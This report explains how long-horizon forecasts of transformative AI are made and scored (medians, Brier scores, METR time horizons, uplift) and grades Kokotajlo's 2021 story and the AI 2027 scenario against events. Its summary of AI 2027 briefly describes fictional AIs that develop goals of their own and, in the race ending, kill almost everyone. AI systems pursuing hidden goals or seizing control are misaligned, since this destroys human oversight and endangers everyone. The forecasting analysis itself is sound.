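# Long-horizon forecasts of transformative AI: how they are written, tested and revised, and whether finer detail makes them more accurate

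## What a long-horizon AI forecast is, and four ways to make one finer

A long-horizon forecast of transformative AI predicts, years ahead, when AI will change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, or how that change will unfold. Company heads, academics, policy analysts and hobbyists all publish such forecasts, and their dates differ by decades. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, compares two of them. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gave 2045 as the median date for the full automation of remote work.

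Part of that gap arises because forecasters are predicting different things. They write about transformative AI, artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work) and superintelligence (AI well beyond people), and they define these terms differently. Ord's forecast is for AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress, and that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. (Language models drafted most of that report; RAND's researchers directed, checked and revised it.) Readers can learn little from a forecast date without knowing which kind of AI it refers to.

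The horizon of a forecast is the time between making it and learning the outcome. The EA Forum's entry on long-range forecasting mentions a threshold of ten years but adds that there is no settled definition. For AI, a horizon of several years is already long.

Anyone deciding how far to trust these forecasts needs to know how people write them and revise them as events come in, whether they contain anything a later reader can check, and whether the finer ones, with exact numbers or a full story, are more accurate than the rough ones. The last two questions are easy to confuse. A detailed forecast is often easier to check, but that does not make it more likely to be right.

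### Probabilities, distributions, stories and plans

The simplest kind of forecast is a probability for an event, such as a 30% chance that some milestone arrives by the end of 2030. A distribution over dates gives more information, because it divides 100% among all the years in which the milestone might arrive, with a share for "never".

A scenario is a dated story of one way events could go. Some authors offer their scenarios as forecasts. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), for example, gave "predictive accuracy" as their goal in *AI 2027*. Readers can compare such a story with what happens each year and count what it got wrong.

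Scenario planners instead write several contrasting stories, do not rank them by probability, and look for actions that would work tolerably well in all of them. Vipul Naik (2014), in *Claim: Scenario planning is preferable to quantitative forecasting*, describes the usual method: combine elements that every story shares with a few critical uncertainties that differ between stories, then list early signs of which story is coming true. A flood plan is no worse if the flood never comes, so a planning scenario should be judged by whether the preparation was useful.

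Naik thought planning the better tool for AI because both hardware and software progress were very uncertain, and numbers from experts who had not thought carefully would give a "fake sense of precision". Writing out a detailed story forces an expert to think about how the parts fit together, though Naik conceded that people can get lost in a make-believe world of their own. One commenter asked why anyone should have to choose between planning and numerical forecasts. Twelve years later, Sarma and colleagues come close to that position. They point out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and that an official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance cannot tell whether a given policy would change that chance. But they also want forecasters to keep producing numbers, tied more closely to the choices that officials face.

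### Mode and median

Newspapers and conversations usually squeeze a distribution over dates into a single year, and there are two common ways to do it. Take an invented forecaster who believes the following about some AI milestone:

| Year | Chance it arrives in that year | Chance it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 12% | 47% |
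| 2030 | 10% | 57% |
| Later or never | 43% | – |

The mode is the single most likely year, 2027. The median is the date by which the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived, and it falls in 2030, where the right-hand column passes 50%. Both describe the same beliefs. The forecaster can truthfully call 2027 the likeliest year and also put the chance that nothing happens in 2027 at 80%. (An ordinary average is no help here: once any probability sits on "never", the average date does not exist.)

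Suppose 2027 passes without the milestone and the forecaster learns nothing else. The remaining 80% must be scaled up to 100%, so 2028 gets 18.75%, 2029 gets 15% and 2030 gets 12.5%. These add up to 46.25%, so the median is now after 2030. The mode has also moved, to 2028, although the forecaster's view of how AI develops has not changed. A later median by itself is therefore weak evidence that someone has changed their mind about the technology.

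Real distributions have the same lopsided shape. Ord describes one by Daniel Kokotajlo, the first-named author of *AI 2027*, for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaks in 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, and the middle 80% of the distribution runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. When Ord groups the same distribution by US presidential term, the current term gets 28% and the next gets 35%, so the next term is the most likely even though the most likely year falls in the current one. Changing the width of the periods can therefore move the mode, but it doesn't affect the median.

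Confusing the mode with the median can make forecasters seem to have changed their view when they haven't, or exaggerate a real change. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) criticizes the Guardian, the Independent and the Washington Post, among others, for comparing the *AI 2027* authors' old mode with newer figures based on medians.

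### Four kinds of granularity

Granularity is how fine a forecast is. A forecast can be fine in one respect and coarse in the others. The table starts from a claim that hardly anyone could refute and makes it finer in one respect at a time.

| What becomes finer | The claim now reads |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | AI will transform the economy. |
| Definition of the milestone | Output per hour in US nonfarm businesses will rise by at least 5% in a single year. |
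| Time steps | Output per hour in US nonfarm businesses will rise by at least 5% in 2032. |
| Named events | Large firms will hand most of their accounting to AI by the end of 2030, and output per hour will then rise by at least 5% in 2032. |
| Probabilities | There is a 4% chance that both of these things will happen. |

The definition matters most, but the one in the second row no longer mentions AI. Output per hour could jump for other reasons, such as a rebound from a recession, and AI could transform a great deal without changing that statistic. A forecaster who wants to keep AI in the claim has to say what kind of change counts. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between changes in what the technology can do, its use by organisations, and the resulting changes in society. These may come years apart.

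A forecast's time steps can be decades, years, quarters or months. Shorter steps lower the probability that an event falls within any one of them, since 2032 is only one of the ten years in the 2030s. Adding named events to a forecast also lowers its probability, because a sequence of events can't be more probable than its least probable event.

The last row replaces a word with a number. "Unlikely" might mean 4% or 30%. A number can also be finer or coarser, as in 4%, "about 5%" or "under 10%". A forecaster could put 17.3% on the claim in the first row, but the result would be precise and meaningless. The opposite is common in stories, which may give a month and a cast of characters for every event but no probabilities.

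### Resolution criteria

Resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether a forecast event has happened. The productivity claim might resolve "yes" if the first full-year figure that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes for 2032 shows a rise of at least 5.0% over 2031, and "no" otherwise. The criteria specify the first figure because statistical agencies revise their data, and a rise of 5.1% in March can become 4.8% by autumn. Careful criteria also specify who judges disputes and what happens if the agency stops publishing the series.

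The accounting half of the claim has no such rule. It names an event and a deadline, but it doesn't define "large" firms or specify whether a human accountant who signs off the AI's work counts as doing the accounting. Two honest people could still disagree in 2031 about whether it had come true.

AGI has this problem on a larger scale. Ord compares forecasters to hikers looking at a mountain whose peak is above the clouds. From the valley, "inside the cloud" is a clear enough idea, but on the slope the mist thickens gradually, and nobody can say at which step they entered. In February 2026 an article in *Nature* argued that the best existing AI already counted as AGI. Ord sets the bar higher but allows that the point is debatable. Without a rule fixed in advance for what counts as AGI, a forecaster who predicted 2026 and one who predicted 2035 could both claim to have been right.

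### Scoring a probability

When a question has resolved, a scoring rule turns the probability and the outcome into a number. The Brier score for one forecast is

(p − outcome)²

where p is the probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Forecasters average it over many questions, and lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The invented forecaster above gave the milestone a 35% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. The score is (0.35 − 1)² = 0.4225 if it arrives in time and (0.35 − 0)² = 0.1225 if it does not.

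The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero for a forecaster who was certain and right, and negative for everyone else, so scores closer to zero are better. For the same 35% forecast, the score is ln(0.35) = −1.05 if the milestone arrives in time and ln(0.65) = −0.43 if it does not.

The two rules diverge for probabilities near 0% or 100%. If one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens, their Brier scores are almost the same (0.980 and 0.998), but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9. A person who gave it 0% gets a Brier score of 1 and a logarithmic score of minus infinity, which no later success can offset. Forecasts about AI often involve rare and drastic events, and for these the choice of rule can decide which forecaster looks better.

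Both rules reward honesty. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster says p, the Brier score will on average be

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first part comes from chance, which no forecaster can avoid. The second is the forecaster's own error, and it is zero only when p equals q. Rounding an 18% chance to 20% adds 0.02², or 0.0004, to the expected penalty per question, which is too small to detect without a very large number of questions.

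A distribution over dates can be scored the same way as a set of yes-or-no questions. If the milestone arrives in 2029, the invented forecaster scores 0.04, 0.12, 0.28 and 0.18 on whether it would arrive by the end of 2027, 2028, 2029 and 2030, an average of about 0.16. Someone who had been certain of 2027 would average 0.5.

All four scores depend on a single event, which makes long forecasts hard to test. A forecaster is "calibrated" if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and checking this takes many separate questions with known answers. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Naik's remedy was to record forecasts about the near and medium future as well, so that people could learn from their errors before the distant date arrived.

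### Time horizon

Forecasters who want a milestone with a number in it often borrow one from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes with a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it. They gathered 170 tasks, mostly in software, that ranged from about a second of work to 30 hours, and paid skilled people to do most of them against the clock. Then they ran each AI system about eight times on every task and fitted a curve:

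probability of success = σ((log h − log t) · β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 1/2. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the AI succeeds half the time, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon, where the same curve crosses 80%, was four to six times shorter.

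A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, which the AI usually finishes much faster. The even chance of success is an average across such tasks, and the chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length, the agent always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Task lengths are based on how long people new to the project take, and the tasks are tidier than most paid work.

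The scale is also limited by the length of the available tasks. In May 2026 METR warned that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks of that length. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns in its full title that measuring such capabilities is becoming more difficult. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and the models did worse where the work called for judgment. A forecast that AI will reach a one-month horizon by some date can be resolved only if someone has built month-long tasks by then.

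### Uplift

Uplift is how many times faster people or companies work with AI than without it. An uplift of 2 halves the time a job takes, and an uplift below 1 is a slowdown. In early 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on tasks that experienced open-source programmers had chosen, and the tasks took 19% longer with AI, an uplift of about 0.84. The follow-up pointed towards a speedup, but METR (2026) called the data unreliable because some programmers would no longer take part if it meant working without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed were withholding tasks they did not want to do without it.

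One way around this is to compare two models. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up the same program, using either an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, or a newer one, Fable 5. Those with the newer model took about 4.4 hours to match the result that those with the older model reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This is the gain over an earlier AI, and the gain over no AI remains unknown.

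The size of the speedup also depends heavily on whether it is measured for coding, for a researcher's total output or for a whole company's research. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, estimated the resulting uplift in a researcher's total output with a standard economic formula, U = M^β, where M is the growth in code and β (different from the β above) is the share of working time spent on coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, uplift is about 2.8. Research also needs computing power, which AI assistance does not multiply, and on one estimate of its importance, the company's research as a whole would go only about 1.8 times faster. All of these figures would be lower if AI writes wordier code than people do, which Kwa thought plausible.

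The spread was wider still in November, after METR's researchers had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in informal polls, staff guessed that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence and estimated that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. A forecast of "tenfold uplift by 2028" would already have come true by the highest staff guess, but would be far from true by METR's estimate.

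## "What 2026 Looks Like": a 2021 story checked against what happened

Most published AI scenarios are too recent to check. *What 2026 looks like* is an exception. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of *AI 2027*, published the blog post in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. It tells the story of AI year by year from 2022 to 2026, and almost all of that period has now passed.

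### Writing forwards

Kokotajlo wrote the post for a two-day online workshop that AI Impacts, a research group, ran in June 2021. Participants wrote short future histories, called "vignettes", criticised the implausible parts of one another's ("Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?"), and then revised their own.

He wrote a history of 2022, assumed that all of it had happened, wrote a history of 2023 on that basis, and so on. The 2024 chapter is therefore a guess about what 2024 would look like if 2022 and 2023 had gone as he described. He objected that most authors choose an ending and then arrange events to reach it, while real events follow from whatever came before. He also wanted an alternative to arguments about abstractions such as fast and slow "takeoff". The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris had asked for someone to write down world GDP for every year until an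 explosion in machine intelligence, because the only consistent version he could produce himself was an extremely fast one.

Kokotajlo found the story hard to write. He had to invent much of the detail, and at several points he kept an event that seemed implausible because he couldn't think of anything more likely. He expected real events to diverge quickly from the story.

The post's original title was *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*. By "median", Kokotajlo meant that he knew of no other story, told in similar detail, that seemed clearly more plausible to him. That is closer to a mode, and it covers only the stories he had thought of. Strictly, a history can't be a median, because whole histories, unlike dates, can't be put in order.

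When Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the story, his median date for advanced AI was about 2029. But in his unfinished draft of the 2027 chapter, AI takes over the world that year, and the "singularity", a runaway technological transformation, follows by 2029 at the latest. One likely reason is that a story built from the most plausible next step each year contains few of the unexpected delays that push a median later.

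The published story stopped at 2026, so nobody outside his circle could check that draft. He said at the time that he wanted feedback before writing further and meant to continue to "singularity/extinction/utopia". He later explained that he had found takeover difficult and confusing to write about. In 2025, introducing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo said he had "chickened out". His co-author Scott Alexander gives another reason in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after the post, and he could not speculate freely in public while he worked there.

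Kokotajlo suspected that many readers who expected advanced AI to take twenty years or more had agreed with the story without noticing where it was heading. The chapters he published cover only the period before transformative AI, so even if all their predictions came true, that would not test his views about takeover.

### Twelve claims and the record

In the story, companies turn language models into chatbots in 2022, excitement peaks in 2023 and fades in 2024, and AI assistants become useful in 2026. Much of the technical progress comes from systems Kokotajlo called "bureaucracies", in which several runs of a model divide up a task and pass work to one another. People now usually call these agents, or agent scaffolds.

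The verdicts below draw mainly on two reviews. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) covers the chapters up to 2024. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview by Collier (2026), Kokotajlo went through the post again.

| Year in the story | Claim | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Newer models, which also learn from images and video, have made GPT-3 obsolete. | Public models in December 2022 were somewhat worse than Kokotajlo had expected. | Predicted slightly too early |
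| 2023 | The biggest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and revenue covers this within about a year. | Training costs passed $100 million, and OpenAI's revenue reached a rate of about $2 billion a year. | Right |
| 2023 | Almost half of the "AI risk community" expects a point of no return by 2030. | Kokotajlo defined neither the community nor the point of no return. | Too vague to judge |
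| 2024 | The US and China fight over chips with export controls and tariffs. | The US restricted chip exports in late 2022. | Right, but predicted about two years too late |
| 2024 | New factories ease the chip shortage. | Factories opened late and the shortage got worse. | Wrong |
| 2024 | Excitement fades as growth in chatbot use slows. | Both kept growing. | Wrong |
| 2024 | AI-assisted propaganda pervades American political discussion online. | Few signs of this have appeared, though good data are scarce. | Mostly wrong |
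| 2025 | AI matches expert players at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. | An AI called Cicero played at a high level in 2022, against people who did not know it was an AI. | Predicted about three years too late |
| 2025 | Developers care less about making models bigger than about running them longer before they answer. | Longer reasoning became a main source of progress. | Right |
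| 2025 | A LessWrong post with over 100 karma (the forum's points) turns out to be mostly AI-written. | Neither Kokotajlo nor Collier could recall one. | Probably wrong |
| 2026 | AI assistants do valuable economic work. | They do. | Right |
| 2026 | Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots. | Kokotajlo puts the number in the billions. | Right, but too low |

The claims about reasoning are the best in the post. In the 2024 chapter, models write themselves notes in a "stream of consciousness", but they get distracted and drift into gibberish. In the 2025 chapter, developers learn to make longer runs useful. Kokotajlo told Collier that at each point he had asked what the obvious next step was. A model that predicts text can learn to write it and become a chatbot. A chatbot can learn to write out intermediate steps and search the web, and then several chatbots can check each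 other's work. He thought he had been "kind of lucky" with the exact years.

He was less right about how developers would get there. He expected them to train language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they mostly used mathematics, coding and web research. He also predicted that assistants in 2026 would play video games with their owners. Kokotajlo now says he should have done more arithmetic on the business case, since processing video is expensive and would bring in little extra revenue. Games also remained hard for general models. According to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red for the first time in May 2026, taking about 112,000 steps.

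In the 2024 chapter, Kokotajlo wrote that nobody would train anything "substantially bigger" than the models of 2023. The 2025 evaluator listed this among his most impressive predictions, but Collier counted it as a miss because companies did train some bigger models, and Kokotajlo agreed with Collier. Both readings are fair, because "substantially" has no fixed size. The chapter's figure for the largest training run, about 5×10²⁵ arithmetic operations, is easier to check. The evaluator first compared it with a model that had used less than a tenth of that, then, after a reader's correction, with xAI's Grok-2, which used about 3×10²⁵. For 2025, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated, with very wide uncertainty, that no company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released that February.

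The story also greatly underestimated improvements in training methods. In its 2025 chapter, better methods have cut the computation needed for a given model to a tenth of its 2020 level. Kokotajlo started from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and expected progress to be about 50% faster than she did. In a retrospective quoted by a commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Alexander put the true rate of improvement at 200% a year, against Cotra's 30%. At 200% a year, the computation needed would fall by a factor of 243 over five years, compared with Kokotajlo's factor of 10.

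The propaganda story is the largest miss, and it takes up much of the 2024 and 2026 chapters. In the story, the internet has split by 2026 into four territories, belonging to the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin. Mormons have built a "Christian Coalition" version with its own email client, social network and payment processor. In August 2021 one reader singled out the discussion of propaganda as especially good. Asked about the propaganda forecast in 2025, Kokotajlo mentioned Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter and Donald Trump's Truth Social, and joked that "maybe things are basically on track". By 2026 he told Collier that he had basically missed, although bot farm operators publish no figures and he remained very unsure of the true effect.

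At the end of the 2026 chapter, Kokotajlo predicted that companies would not settle on chatbots that flatly deny having feelings, because users would find them boring. He counts this as partly right. The early denials did not last, but companies have since gone in different directions, and he thinks he gave market pressure too much weight. He also predicted that AI products would not yet have sped up world economic growth by 2026, which he now considers slightly too cautious.

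### Counting the hits

The 2025 evaluator picked out 35 statements from the first three chapters that could count as predictions, and marked each from 0 to 2 for correctness and from 1 to 5 for difficulty. A difficulty of 1 meant that the thing "was already generally known", and 5 meant that there had been no trend to base the prediction on. The marking took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, with an occasional web search. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, commented on the first marks, and the evaluator changed several.

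The yearly counts add up to 19 claims right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. The evaluation's total row gives 8 and 6 for the last two, an error that a reader noticed. The share of claims that were right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. Technical claims seemed to be more accurate than claims about society, and when Kokotajlo was wrong about AI's abilities, he tended to underestimate them.

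The average mark for correctness was 1.43, although the yearly counts imply 1.34. The average of correctness times difficulty was 3.37. Dividing 3.37 by 1.43 gives the typical difficulty of the claims that earned the marks, about 2.4, which is between "expert consensus" and "speculative but on trend". The research group Arb had marked Isaac Asimov's predictions on the same scale and found averages of 0.82 for correctness and 2.50 for correctness times difficulty, which gives a difficulty of about 3. Kokotajlo was right more often than Asimov, but his claims were easier and looked only one to three years ahead, compared with an average of 36 years for Asimov's.

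Choosing the 35 statements also took judgment. "The hype is building" counts as one prediction, and so does a detailed claim about training costs. The evaluator also asked o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to extract predictions from the text. It missed several but found two valid ones that the evaluator had overlooked, including one that contained the word "predict". When o3-mini scored the claims without web access, its correctness scores differed from the evaluator's by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2.

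### Hindsight and the forgotten stories

Kokotajlo attached no probabilities to his claims, so nobody can give the post a Brier score. Excluding the nine ambiguous claims, his score would be about 0.23 if he had given every claim a 90% probability, and about 0.20 if he had given every claim 70%. The same 19 hits and 7 misses could have come from an overconfident forecaster or a well-calibrated one. Since he expected the story to go wrong quickly, his own probabilities might well have been too low.

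The 35 claims are also not independent tests, because many depend on one prediction, that language models would keep improving and become popular as chatbots. Anyone who predicted that in 2021 would have gotten a whole group of the claims right.

Collier recalls that few people were making such predictions in 2021. But the day after Kokotajlo published the post, he learned that Chinese chatbots already had ten million users and were bringing in $420 million a year, so his prediction that people would pay for chatbots in 2022 described something already happening. He also recalls that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic thought the story seemed about right. His forecasts departed from public opinion much more than from what insiders believed.

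Rating difficulty afterwards is also risky, because once something has happened, it is easy to see the trend that led to it. The evaluator gave every wrong claim a difficulty of at least 3. Perhaps Kokotajlo got only hard claims wrong, or perhaps failed predictions look more far-fetched in 2025 than they did in 2021. Ratings from people who had not yet seen the outcomes would settle this, but nobody collected them.

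The summaries most people read are more selective than the evaluation. On the *AI 2027* website, Kokotajlo and his co-authors concede that the post "got many things wrong", then list four successes: written chains of reasoning, longer running times, export controls on chips, and $100 million training runs. They name no failures. The first two successes are closely related, and the story dated the export controls two years too late. Alexander wrote "He got it all right", then listed chip controls, Diplomacy and propaganda as exceptions. Someone who wanted to give the opposite impression could list as failures the predicted end of the chip shortage, fading excitement, flood of propaganda and divided internet.

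Survivorship bias is harder to correct for. Suppose twenty people had each written a scenario in 2021, and each had an independent 10% chance of doing this well by luck. The chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, and people would remember that one. The actual number of comparable stories is unknown. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) describes two small workshops and a collection of vignettes, but no systematic method for choosing an unbiased set of scenarios. Scoring all the comparable stories on the same scale would show how far Kokotajlo's stood out.

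There is some evidence that the post's accuracy was not pure luck. People admired it before most of its predictions could be checked, so its fame is not entirely due to the ones that came true. Kokotajlo also challenged critics, in advance, to produce a story from 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate. The challenge is reasonable, but it leaves the searching to the critics. A better check is to collect predictions first and score them all later, as *2025 in AI predictions* does for statements by many people, both well known and obscure. Several turned out false. One person expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, by the end of 2025, but the best model reached about 37%.

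Collier asked Kokotajlo how much his record should raise her confidence in his later forecasts. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," he replied. He thought *AI 2027* was harder to get right in one respect, because it depends on more changes in the technology, even though it forecasts fewer years ahead.

### The workshop format

The post also became a model for a group exercise. *Scenario Forecasting Workshop* (2024), a report by organisers including Lifland, describes three sessions. Participants first wrote a scenario in five stages, from the present to superintelligence. They then reviewed, discussed and revised one another's scenarios in groups of three, and had time for more discussion and revision in the last session.

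The guiding question in the reviews was what median date a participant would give for superintelligence if they "were to observe this person's scenario through stage X". Participants answered similar questions about the chance that humanity would lose control of its future and the chance that things would go well.

In an invented example, a reviewer's median is 2040. A colleague's forecast has AI doing most of the programming at leading labs in stage 2 and running whole research projects in stage 3. The reviewer says that stage 2 happening would move the median only to 2038, and that stage 3 happening too would move it to 2031. Both now know that the reviewer mainly doubts the step from programming to research. Another reviewer might agree that stage 3 is likely but not change their median much, because they expect factories or energy supplies to hold superintelligence back. Comparing only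 the two reviewers' dates would not reveal that they disagree about what stage 3 would show.

Nearly all of the 23 people who filled in the feedback survey said the workshop had been a good use of their time, and they generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion. These answers don't show whether their forecasts improved. Lifland thought the main benefit was that the workshop got people to do something they had already wanted to do.

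Romeo Dean, another future co-author of *AI 2027*, and a colleague ran a version for a student group, with two hours of reading and discussion and four hours of alternating between silent writing and small-group talk. They removed the step in which people estimated probabilities from one another's scenarios, and thought this improved the exercise. They replaced it with numerical forecasts of seven AI benchmarks for 31 January 2025, using private questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. They found seven too many for the time and recommended about three.

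Six participants in the original workshop agreed to publish their scenarios in March 2024, three of them anonymously. They did so before anyone could know which scenarios would hold up, so grading all six would avoid much of the hindsight bias that affects judgments of Kokotajlo's post.

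## AI 2027: how the scenario was written and how it has been graded

Kokotajlo published *AI 2027*, the sequel to his 2021 story, on 3 April 2025 with four co-authors and his nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. It covers the automation of AI research, superintelligence, and the years up to 2030, all of which the earlier post left out. It also attaches many more numbers to dates, so people have already been able to grade it several times.

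The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that stands for whichever American AI company is in the lead. Its AI agents are clumsy in 2025 and useful by 2026, especially for coding. In February 2027 China steals OpenBrain's best model. In March OpenBrain builds a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but faster and more cheaply. Copies of it speed up research on its successors, and by about the end of the year the AIs are far better than people at every mental task. Meanwhile there are signs that the AIs have goals of their own, and a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending OpenBrain carries on, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending the company switches to a safer way of building AI and narrowly keeps control.

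### Period by period

Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, he recalled in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an AXRP podcast interview with Daniel Filan. Thomas Larsen, who had founded an AI policy group, joined in mid-2024. Romeo Dean worked on chips and security, and Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 using his 2021 method of writing forwards, one period at a time, until they reached an ending. They say they then scrapped the story and started again many times. They reached the race ending first.

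For 2025 and 2026, the team relied heavily on extending straight-line trends in computing power, training methods and benchmark scores. From 2027 they projected faster progress, because by then the scenario has AI doing much of the research. More than 100 people commented on drafts, and the team also ran about 25 war games. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, eight to fourteen people play for four hours, from a starting point set in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. Most games end with superintelligence. All of them include cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few end in a world war.

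The games start in April 2027 because that is the last point in the story that feels to the team "anywhere close to a robust prediction". Players who begin from the same position reach very different outcomes, so the rest of the scenario, including most of what made *AI 2027* famous, is one path out of many.

Adding detail made the story less likely to come true, and the authors knew it. For example, they had to give the AIs a particular goal, and Lifland recalls putting the chance of the one they chose at perhaps 10% or 20%. But a story that always follows the most likely next event can leave out things that will probably happen. Lifland's example is a drastic event with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. The most likely version of each month excludes it, yet the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. The team tried to avoid writing a future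 that was too normal, and Lifland thinks they should have included more strange events, although each one gives critics something to object to.

Dates have a similar problem, which readers raised in the comments on *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an early outside grading. No step can take less than zero time, but any step can take several times longer than expected. Suppose a story has five steps, and each most likely takes four months but takes six on average. A story that uses the most likely duration for every step finishes in 20 months, but the average total is 30 months.

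Lifland told Filan that the team wrote a second ending partly to work out what success would look like, and partly because they worried that a single ending would make them seem too sure of it. They tried to write a good ending that didn't depend on solving the safety problem within two or three months, but they couldn't make the international politics believable, and the slowdown ending they published still depends on luck.

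### Numbers and dates

A panel beside the text shows the state of the world at each point in the story, and the footnotes contain more forecasts. In mid-2025 the best agents score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks on which a typical skilled person gets about 70%. In early 2026 the best agents score 80%, OpenBrain is worth $1 trillion, and its training methods are improving 50% faster than they would without AI.

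The team did much of the computing-power forecast early and could adjust it without rewriting the plot. Moving the superhuman coder to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting, and Lifland said the team made few changes of that kind for this reason, even though it finished the supporting forecasts of timelines late in the project. In a reply to a reader, Kokotajlo and colleagues said they had formed their views on dates and mostly finished writing before METR published its time-horizon graph. People who treat the graph as the basis for the scenario's dates are therefore mistaken.

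During the project, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028. The story stayed in 2027 because he still thought that was the most likely year and because, as Alexander admitted in Astral Codex Ten, "it would be annoying to change". A date in a story is harder to revise than a probability because much of the plot depends on it, so writers may keep a date they no longer believe.

### What the authors claimed for it

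On the website, Kokotajlo and colleagues call the scenario their "best guess" and compare their task to predicting how a third world war would go if it broke out in 2027. Alexander suggested thinking of the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was roughly an 80% chance of slower progress. So the authors expected progress to be slower than in the scenario, and slower progress alone can't show that their forecasts were wrong.

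The authors considered their forecast up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than what followed. During 2027, the scenario's AIs go from mostly doing a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at every task. The authors thought this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, so a change that takes a year in the story could take anywhere from about two and a half months to five years.

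The *AI 2027* team also invited challenges, offering $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing their minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. Lifland told AXRP that the alternatives they received were less exciting than the team had hoped. Without similarly detailed scenarios from the same month, nobody can say whether *AI 2027* did better than other forecasters would have.

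### The February 2026 grading

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. The authors' method was to write a detailed trajectory, wait, estimate how fast real progress was following it, and then speed up or slow down the rest of the trajectory. The estimate is a pace multiplier, the speed of real progress divided by the speed the scenario predicted, so 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast.

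A simple way to calculate the pace is to divide the time the story took to reach some level by the time it took in reality. In the story, the leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI, worth $300 billion when the scenario came out, reached $500 billion in October. The rise took two to three months in the story and about six in reality, so the real pace was between a third and a half of the scenario's, depending on which day in June is used. Lifland gives it as 44%.

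There were 15 quantitative predictions. The main results were:

| Measure | Predicted | Actual | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% | Well behind |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| OpenAI's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 0.44 |
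| 80% time horizon for coding | Two different curves | – | 1.04 or 0.66 |
| Uplift in AI software research | Higher than in early 2025 | About the level first assumed for early 2025 | 0.17 |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Rapid growth, except perhaps in the largest training run | Mostly on pace |

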